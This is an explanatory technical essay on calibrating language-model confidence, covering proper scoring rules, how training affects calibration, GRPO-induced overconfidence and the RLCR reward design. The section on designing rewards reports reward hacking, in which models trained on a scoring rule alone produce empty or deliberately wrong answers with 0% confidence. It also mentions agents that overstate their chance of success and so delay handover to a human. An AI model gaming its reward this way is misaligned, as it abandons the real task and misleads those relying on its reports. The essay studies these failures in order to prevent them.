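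The choice of rule sometimes makes no difference to how two models rank. Below a threshold of 0.3, Models A and B both answer every question. Between 0.3 and 0.6, B does better because it declines the questions it usually gets wrong. Between 0.6 and 0.9, B does better because it still answers some questions while A declines them all. Above 0.9, neither model answers any. Since A never does better than B, no proper rule can rank A above B.

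*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probabilities from several forecasters, checked the weighting numerically. In one simulated setting, simple averaging had a log score shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round, and the weighted sum over thresholds gave the same figure. The paper notes that the Brier score can rank the combining methods differently.

A developer who knows roughly where users' thresholds lie can build a scoring rule to match them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task. A concern in the paper is that agents may report a high chance of success and then fail, which can delay a handover to a human. The paper tests the Brier score, the log loss and a bounded rule with weights proportional to t(1 − t)³, which are highest at a threshold of 0.25.

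These weights may not serve the purpose. With the losses defined above, an agent that is certain of success and fails gets half the penalty of one that is certain of failure and succeeds. Only 3% of the weight lies between 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 20% for the Brier score, so an agent that reports 90% when its success rate is 70% receives a very small penalty. Swapping the two exponents would put 39% of the weight in that range.

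According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that the AUROC of a calibrated classifier also amounts to a mixture of threshold losses, but with undesirable weights. A developer who uses AUROC to compare models has therefore chosen how to weight the thresholds, probably without noticing.

### Calibration and informativeness in the Brier score

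A proper score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and for the Brier score it is easy to separate them again. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a well-known version of the split in 1973. If all the answers in each group have the same confidence, then

Brier score = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b)

The first sum measures miscalibration. It resembles the ECE, except that it squares the gaps. The second sum measures how uninformative the groups are. It is lowest when each group is entirely correct or entirely incorrect, and it doesn't depend on the groups' confidences.

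| | Calibration part | Informativeness part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

Model A has one group of answers, 60% of which are right, so its informativeness part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B's two groups contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. Model C separates its answers no better than Model A does, and also has a penalty of 0.35² = 0.1225 for being 35 points overconfident.

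A model's Brier score can improve while its calibration gets worse. Suppose a developer trains Model A until it separates its answers as well as Model B does, but with confidences of 100% and 40% instead of 90% and 30%. The new model is ten points overconfident on every answer, so the calibration part of its score rises from 0 to 0.01. The informativeness part falls from 0.24 to 0.15, so the Brier score still improves from 0.24 to 0.16. Anyone who reported only the total would probably describe this as an improvement in calibration. The developer could remove the 0.01 by relabelling the two groups as 90% and 30%, but would have to measure the parts separately to know it was there.

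The scores of two calibrated systems can differ only in the informativeness part. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) makes this point for proper rules in general. It also warns that strict properness guarantees the best expected score for the true probabilities, but guarantees nothing in general about forecasts that are only close to them. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody knows the best achievable score. A Brier score of 0.15 might be the best possible for one set of questions and a poor result for another.

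The score also rates only the confidence, so the model Kalai and colleagues describe, which is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, would get a perfect score of 0. Developers therefore combine the rule with a reward for right answers.

### The accuracy argument for probabilities

Properness concerns what someone who already has a probability should report. Philosophers have used the same scores to address the more basic question of why degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. An older answer was that people who break those laws will accept bets that are sure to lose money. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (James Joyce, 1998) offered an answer that doesn't depend on betting, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it at length.

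Someone who is 60% confident that a claim is true and 60% confident that it is false violates the laws of probability, which require the two figures to add up to 100%. Her total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. If she had 50% confidence in each, it would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. She can therefore work out, without learning anything about the claim, that 50% and 50% would be more accurate.

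The same is true of any pair that doesn't add up to 100%. If the two confidences are the coordinates of a point, the possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Brier penalty is the squared distance to the correct corner. The points that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between the corners. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it shortens the distance to both corners. From a point on the line, any move increases the distance to at least one corner.

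The result also holds for some measures of inaccuracy other than squared distance. With log loss, the total penalty in this example is 1.43 for 60% and 60%, compared with 1.39 for 50% and 50%. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to all continuous, strictly proper rules that add up penalties claim by claim. But it fails for the linear rule from the start of this section. That rule's penalty is the absolute difference between the confidence and the truth, so the total for 60% and 60% is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as for 50% and 50%.

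The linear rule does even worse with three possibilities. Someone who gives one third to each gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33. Someone who gives 0% to all three, although one of them must be true, gets a penalty of exactly 1. The rule therefore rates the second person as more accurate whichever of the three is true, even though their answers break the laws of probability. Patrick Maher raised the linear rule as an objection to Joyce in 2002.

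Joyce's side needs a non-circular reason to reject the linear rule. One reply is that anyone who knows a three-sided die is fair should surely give one third to each side, so a measure of accuracy seems defective if she would expect a better score by switching to 0% for each. This is a good reason to require properness, at least for probabilities that somebody could have excellent evidence for. But it assumes that such evidence supports confidences that obey the laws of probability, which a determined critic could reject.

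Even among proper rules, the same change in confidence can improve the score under one rule and worsen it under another. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a claim and 30% in its negation. Moving to 78% and 22% lowers her Brier penalty whether or not the claim is true, but it raises her log loss if the claim is true. If she didn't know which measure was right, she would have no reason to make that move. But moving to 80% and 20% lowers both penalties whether or not the claim is true, so she has reason to change her original confidences under either measure.

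The accuracy argument is therefore convincing for anyone who accepts strictly proper scores, but weaker as a proof that everyone must accept them. Developers who already train with such a score can apply the argument directly. For example, if a model gives 60% to a statement and 60% to its negation, replacing both with 50% improves the pair's total Brier score and total log loss whether the statement is true or false.

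### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

Two people can give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads for different reasons. One has tossed it thousands of times and knows it is fair. The other knows that it has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Researchers call chance in the process itself aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge about the process epistemic uncertainty. A single probability doesn't distinguish between them, so some machine learning methods have the model give a second-order report, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities. The person with the fair coin would put all the weight on 50%, and the other would put half on 0% and half on 100%.

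Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a scoring rule could reward honesty in such reports. They considered losses of the usual kind, which compare each report with one observed outcome, and found no strictly proper rule. Their definition of the expected loss shows why. Both people think that heads has a 50% chance, so for any report R, each of them expects a loss of

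0.5 × L(R, heads) + 0.5 × L(R, tails)

The formula is the same for both people, so any report that is best for one is best for the other. A strictly proper rule would have to make a different report uniquely best for each, which is impossible.

Some rules are proper but not strictly proper, such as applying the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution. That rule would give both people the same score, so they would have no reason to reveal the difference between them. The paper's theorems also exclude many rules that are merely proper, under conditions on how the loss behaves. Bengs and colleagues conclude only that there "seems to be" no strictly proper rule for second-order reports.

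A 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues shows a flaw in a common training method, which draws probabilities from the learner's reported distribution and averages their Brier scores. That average equals the Brier score of the distribution's mean plus its variance, so any spread adds to the penalty. The learner therefore does best by claiming to know the probability exactly, even after very few observations. In the paper's simulation with a fair coin, the best report had a spread of 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000 tosses, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

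Some methods add a penalty for claiming too much certainty, but the uncertainty a model then reports depends largely on the penalty weight the developer chose. With a weight of 0.1, the spread was 7.38 after 10 tosses and 1.58 after 100,000. With a weight of 10, it was 9.96 after 10 tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000, even though that many tosses determine the probability very precisely.

This limit does little harm for many decisions. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, points out that someone who acts on the prediction alone can't do better than to treat calibrated probabilities as the true ones. She thinks second-order uncertainty is still worth having, for communicating beliefs and for finding out why a model went wrong. The limit also matters less for questions with a fixed answer. Australia's capital either is or isn't Canberra, so a model's 70%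 confidence in that answer reflects only missing knowledge, and a second-order report would just repeat it as 70% on "certainly right" and 30% on "certainly wrong". The limit matters most where the cases themselves are uncertain, as in many medical diagnoses.

In those situations, a developer can get around the limit by collecting more than one outcome per case. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that gives a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. With one doctor's verdict per scan, half the verdicts are "cast" whether the scans are truly ambiguous or the model just can't read them. With two independent verdicts per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are truly ambiguous, and never if the scans are clear but the model can't read them. *Are Uncertainty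 Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) notes that the result of Bengs and colleagues covers a particular form of objective and doesn't apply to methods that train a model to match a target distribution.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their model predicts two independent answers to the same question, and is given the first before it predicts the second. If the model already has the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't change its prediction for the second. If the prediction does shift, the size of the shift measures the model's uncertainty about the true probabilities. For the fair coin, the predicted chance of heads stays at 50% after one head, while for the coin with two identical sides it jumps to 100%. Ordinary log loss on the pairs is enough to train the model to do this, because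 each pair is an observed outcome and the usual guarantee of properness applies.

Johnson and colleagues found that the method estimated the model's ignorance better than existing techniques on ambiguous images. Their language experiments are weaker evidence about chatbots because they used synthetic data. The method also needs a second answer for each case. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible to collect. For example, a patient's health outcome happens only once.

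## Finding out what ordinary training has done to confidence

Most developers who want calibrated confidence start with a model that has already been through pre-training and some post-training. Pre-training usually leaves a model's token probabilities well calibrated, and post-training usually makes them less so. The confidence a model states in words or figures is often poorly calibrated from the start. A developer therefore has to find out which of these problems her model has before choosing a remedy.

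### Why text prediction produces calibrated probabilities

Pre-training minimises the log loss on each next token. That loss is strictly proper, but properness alone guarantees nothing about a model whose probabilities differ from the true ones, as every real model's do.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the missing condition. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss. An adjustment here is a fixed rule that replaces one confidence with another, regardless of the question. Model C, which gives 95% to every answer and gets 60% of them right, is not calibrated, because replacing every 95% with 60% would cut its average log loss from 1.23 to 0.67. No adjustment would lower the expected loss of Model A, which gives 60% to every answer,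 so it is calibrated. Model B predicts much better than Model A on the same questions, so a calibrated model's predictions can be far from the best possible.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It only considers gentle adjustments, in which similar confidences get similar corrections. Let G be the largest reduction in the Brier score that a gentle adjustment can achieve, and let E be the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that doesn't use bins. Then

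E² ≤ G ≤ 2E

For Model C, E is 0.35 and G is 0.35², or 0.1225. If G is close to 0, E must be too. Similar bounds hold for the log loss, with the adjustments applied to ln(q / (1 − q)), the number that a network typically converts into the probability q.

The argument that large networks meet this condition is informal. A network could carry out a gentle adjustment with a few extra layers, so training has probably already found any adjustment that would noticeably lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove this only for idealised training procedures, such as one that finds the best trade-off between loss and complexity.

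The condition can fail when the model is too simple to make the adjustment. In the paper's example, one class has values spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The probability of the second class should be 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is badly miscalibrated even though it minimises the log loss.

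It can also fail when there is little training data. A network that has memorised a small training set may have no easy way left to lower its loss on that set, even though a simple adjustment would lower its loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers from around 2017 were overconfident. Many large language models are trained on each piece of text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

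### From tokens to whole answers

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with A, B, C or D, the whole answer is one token, so calibrated token probabilities are also calibrated confidences. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the confidence.

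Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the reasoning about adjustments also applies to this measure. Suppose that on questions where a base model's most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its log loss by making those answers less likely. But it generates text one token at a time, so to make this adjustment it would have to predict, before the first token, how its answers will be distributed. The researchers therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they have to work through a problem first.

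More than 650 evaluations largely supported this. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

The theory covers only training with the log loss, which includes supervised fine-tuning. In one family of models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) was significantly miscalibrated. This may be why gpt-4.1, a post-trained model, often gave wrong majority answers even when most of its samples agreed.

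### Why a calibrated text predictor makes mistakes

Calibrated text prediction also leads to false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the production of valid statements with the recognition of them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of the test that the model mislabels, then

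error rate when generating ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often they appear in the training text.

The model can mislabel a statement in two ways, and both lead to errors in the text it generates. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. If it rejects valid statements, each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, even if they are common in the training text. When δ is small, the model must put about as much probability at or below that threshold as the training text does, and whatever the rejected valid statements don't account for must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements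 and errors each make up half the test.

Pre-training tends to make δ small, for the same reason that it produces calibrated token probabilities. If δ isn't 0, the model could lower its log loss by scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down together.

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern helps a model recognise the right date for someone whose birthday it has never seen. To estimate how often such people come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays the model has to produce will be new to it, and it will get nearly all of those wrong.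 (The birthdays that appear once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them.)

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from that 20%. With N training examples, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, where s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once. For a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. For one million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple version of the claim needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples.

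A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and the bound allows this. If 5% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know" and all of the model's are, δ is 0.95 and the minimum error rate falls below 0. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines to answer anything else.

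The claim that an error-free model can't be calibrated refers to calibration as a text predictor, which means producing statements about as often as they appear in the training text. A model that answers only when it is certain, and is always right, fails that test, but its 100% confidence matches its accuracy. Developers can therefore teach a model to decline to answer without making its confidence less accurate.

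### What post-training does to calibration

In 2023, OpenAI published an early example of training damaging a model's calibration. Two plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. The plots cover only one model and don't show which part of the later training caused the damage.

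*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. It tests each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the assistant's. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised the ECE of the option probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

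Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers makes token probabilities more extreme. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model had probably already gone through some post-training, so this rise adds to any damage done earlier.

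The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, recalculated from the results for each set because two of the published averages don't match those results. "Overconfidence" is the gap between confidence and accuracy, measured only in bins where confidence is higher than accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
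| Token probabilities, after | 60% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

A model's ECE can fall because it gets more answers right, so the improvement in both cases does not rule out that training damaged calibration. If Model C's accuracy rose from 60% to 75% while its confidence rose from 95% to 99%, its ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.24, although it would be even more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

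Ma and colleagues use the overconfidence measure to avoid this problem, but the values they report are often higher than the ECE, which their formula doesn't allow. They may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. The measure also improved for stated confidence. The clearest damage is therefore to discrimination, which fell for both readings. After training, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

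This correctness-only reward pushes probabilities to extremes for the same reason the linear scoring rule does. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the first is right with probability p. If the model gives the first answer with probability q and otherwise gives the second, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the same as under the linear rule. When p is 0.7, the log loss is lowest if the model gives the first answer 70% of the time, but the correctness-only reward is highest if it always gives that answer. Training on this reward therefore pushes the answer's token probability towards 100%, though the answer is right only 70% of the time. Any mixture of right responses earns the same reward, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to claim that the best policy always puts all its probability on one response. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so it gives the model no reason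 to state its confidence honestly.

### How base models can be both calibrated and overconfident

Base models can look well or poorly calibrated depending on how their confidence is measured. Many papers describe them as well calibrated, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidences of uncalibrated base models cluster on a few values and separate errors from correct answers less well than their token probabilities do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took several measures of confidence from the same six models, and the table gives the average ECE for each measure.

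| | Base models | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The base models are well calibrated in the first row and very overconfident in the last. The stated percentages look especially bad because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options separately, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65. Unlike option probabilities, stated percentages can add up to more than 100%.

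Pre-training can leave a base model well calibrated about what text comes next but poorly calibrated in the confidence it states. The log loss trains the model to predict which figure a writer would put after an answer, not whether the answer is right. If most writers put "90%", the model may be well calibrated in predicting that figure, even though the answers before it are right only half the time.

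Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated in post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that favored stated confidence, but they found the opposite themselves. So did Ma and colleagues, who asked only about the model's chosen answer. A developer therefore can't assume that either measure is reliable without testing it.

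### How GRPO can make a good reward produce overconfidence

Ma and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and each response i gets a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each response:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

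Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward depends only on correctness and one of four responses is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong response gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

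Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence when outcomes are random. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event and used the negative of the log loss as the reward, so honest predictions should earn the highest reward.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model predicts 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in a group of four. The second and third columns show each prediction's reward minus the group mean. The last two show the average advantage over many such events.

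| Prediction | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a prediction of 90% the highest average advantage. Without this division, 90% has the lowest and the honest 70% has the highest. The standard deviation is 0.15 when the event happens and 0.52 when it doesn't, so dividing by it magnifies a bold prediction's small gain nearly seven times but its large loss only about twice.

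The effect also reinforces itself. The bias is very small when predictions are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, but as they concentrate above 50%, the two standard deviations move apart, which pushes the predictions even higher.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With GRPO, the predictions went to 1% for categories below 50% and to 99% for categories above it. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

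Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological experiments to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement-learning methods that don't use this division, scored 0.038 and 0.040. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical difference, because they evaluated all the models at the same late stage of training. The GRPO model's reward on validation data had begun to fall much earlier, and most developers would have stopped there.

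Bereket and Leskovec show a case where the training algorithm undermines a proper reward. This doesn't explain the damage that Ma and colleagues measured. With a correctness-only reward, division changes the size of the advantages in a group but not their direction, so the pressure towards extreme probabilities comes from the reward itself. Bereket and Leskovec's analysis also assumes that every prediction in a group is about the same outcome. When a model states its confidence in its own answers, some answers in the group may be right and others wrong, so the bias could be larger or smaller.

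### Diagnosing a given model

A developer should begin by collecting token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, all on the same set of questions, similar to those the model will get in use. She should also record the exact prompts. If only the stated confidence is poor, she may be able to use one of the other two measures instead. But good token probabilities won't help users who see only the stated figure.

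For each measure, she should look at the AUROC before the ECE. Relabelling can fix a high ECE, but it can't fix an AUROC near 0.5, so in that case she needs a different measure or more training. She should also check the average confidence on wrong answers, since a rise in accuracy can hide growing overconfidence.

Next, the developer should find out how much of the overconfidence comes from the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same MMLU answers either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. For OpenAI's proprietary model GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. Moving the answer into the user's message takes much less work than retraining, and it reduced the calibration error. But confidence still didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong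 ones, so the developer should check the AUROC again after the change.

If a model reasons before it answers, she should also compare its confidence before and after the reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. Testing at only one of these points could therefore be misleading.

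If the base model is available, running the same tests on it will show whether post-training caused the problem. *SupportCal* (2026) makes this comparison on medical exam questions and finds that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions. Testing a saved copy from each training stage, as *BaseCal* (2026) does with the open model Olmo 2, is even better. If the base model's token probabilities are already poor, the likely causes include questions that differ from its training text and answers that depend on long reasoning. Developers who have access only to a finished commercial model can measure its overconfidence but can't trace it to a stage of training.

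If the problem appears during reinforcement learning, the developer should check both the reward and the formula for the advantage. A reward based only on correctness does not encourage honest confidence reports, so she will need to change it. If the reward is already a proper score but the predictions pile up near 0% and 100%, she should remove the division by the standard deviation from the advantage formula and retrain.

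## Designing a reward for both right answers and honest confidence

Developers reward a model for correct answers and use a proper scoring rule to reward honest confidence, because either reward alone gives the model no reason to meet the other goal. They have to balance the two rewards, because the model may give up on hard questions if confidence counts for too much.

### Why a scoring rule fails on its own

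Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and its reward is the negative of the Brier score. If it tries and honestly reports 70%, it gets −0.09 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one, which averages −0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports 0%, it gets 0 every time.

Weather forecasters can't exploit the Brier score like this, because they can't control the rain. A language model writes the answer it then rates, so it can choose an answer that it can easily predict will be right or wrong. An answer that is certain to be right also scores 0, but answers that are certain to be wrong are much easier to produce.

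Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They trained a small model with the Brier score alone and with the log loss alone, and in both cases it gave at most three right answers in 10,000. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found the same loss of accuracy in a larger model that had already learned to answer well. After further training on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

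A developer can prevent the collapse by applying the confidence reward only to the text after the answer, so that training doesn't change how the model answers. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.53). They got better results by rewarding correctness and confidence together.

### Adding a reward for correctness

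Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, the model gets

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

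In the last form, misreporting confidence lowers the expected reward by (q − p)², so the model does best by reporting it honestly, for an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for deliberate nonsense.

The incentive to try is weak on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward would add 0.10 in both cases.

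Doubling the Brier term breaks the guarantee. An honest model then earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so giving up earns a higher reward. The table shows what an honest attempt earns on average under four rewards. Giving up earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
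|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log loss, a model earns more reward by giving up than by answering whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Under the log loss, it did so nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but no right answers. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

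### What RLCR did to a real model

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

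The training questions came from HotpotQA, in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues altered the set so that a third of the questions came with both key paragraphs, a third with one, and a third with neither. The model therefore met many questions that it could answer only from memory or by guessing. One of them asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the supporting paragraphs removed. The RLCR model reasoned from his French and Italian films, answered "French", and gave a confidence of 40%. The model trained only for correctness answered "American". (The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French".)

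The experiments compared RLCR with the base model and with a model trained on a correctness-only reward. They also tested four ways to get better confidences for the correctness-only model's answers. Two used a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained with either the log loss or the Brier score to predict whether an answer was right. The third used a probe, a simple linear model applied to the network's internal state, and the fourth used the average token probability of the answer.

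The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and then averages over six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
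| with log loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| with token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Like Model C, the correctness-only model gives almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. RLCR cuts the ECE to 0.03 and loses 0.9 points of accuracy, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. MIT's claim that the method loses no accuracy is therefore slightly imprecise but fair. On the altered questions, which are closer to the training data, RLCR lowers the ECE from 0.54 to 0.08 and accuracy from 46.0% to 44.4%.

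The log loss classifier comes fairly close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but the developer has to train and run a second large model. On unfamiliar questions, the classifier's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.58, while RLCR keeps an AUROC of 0.68 and has the lowest average ECE.

Even so, an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large, and the errors go in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the RLCR model is right 91% of the time and has an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, because the model is wrong only 9% of the time, so most of the error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it is right 12% of the time and has an ECE of 0.34, most of which must be overconfidence. The model got a little under half of its training questions right, and its confidence probably stays too close to the levels that suited them. TriviaQA,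 another set of factual questions, was the only set on which the ECE dropped to 0.06.

### Mathematics, and the value of reasoning about doubt

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They kept only problems with numerical answers, because a program can check those almost perfectly, and checking errors had made training unstable.

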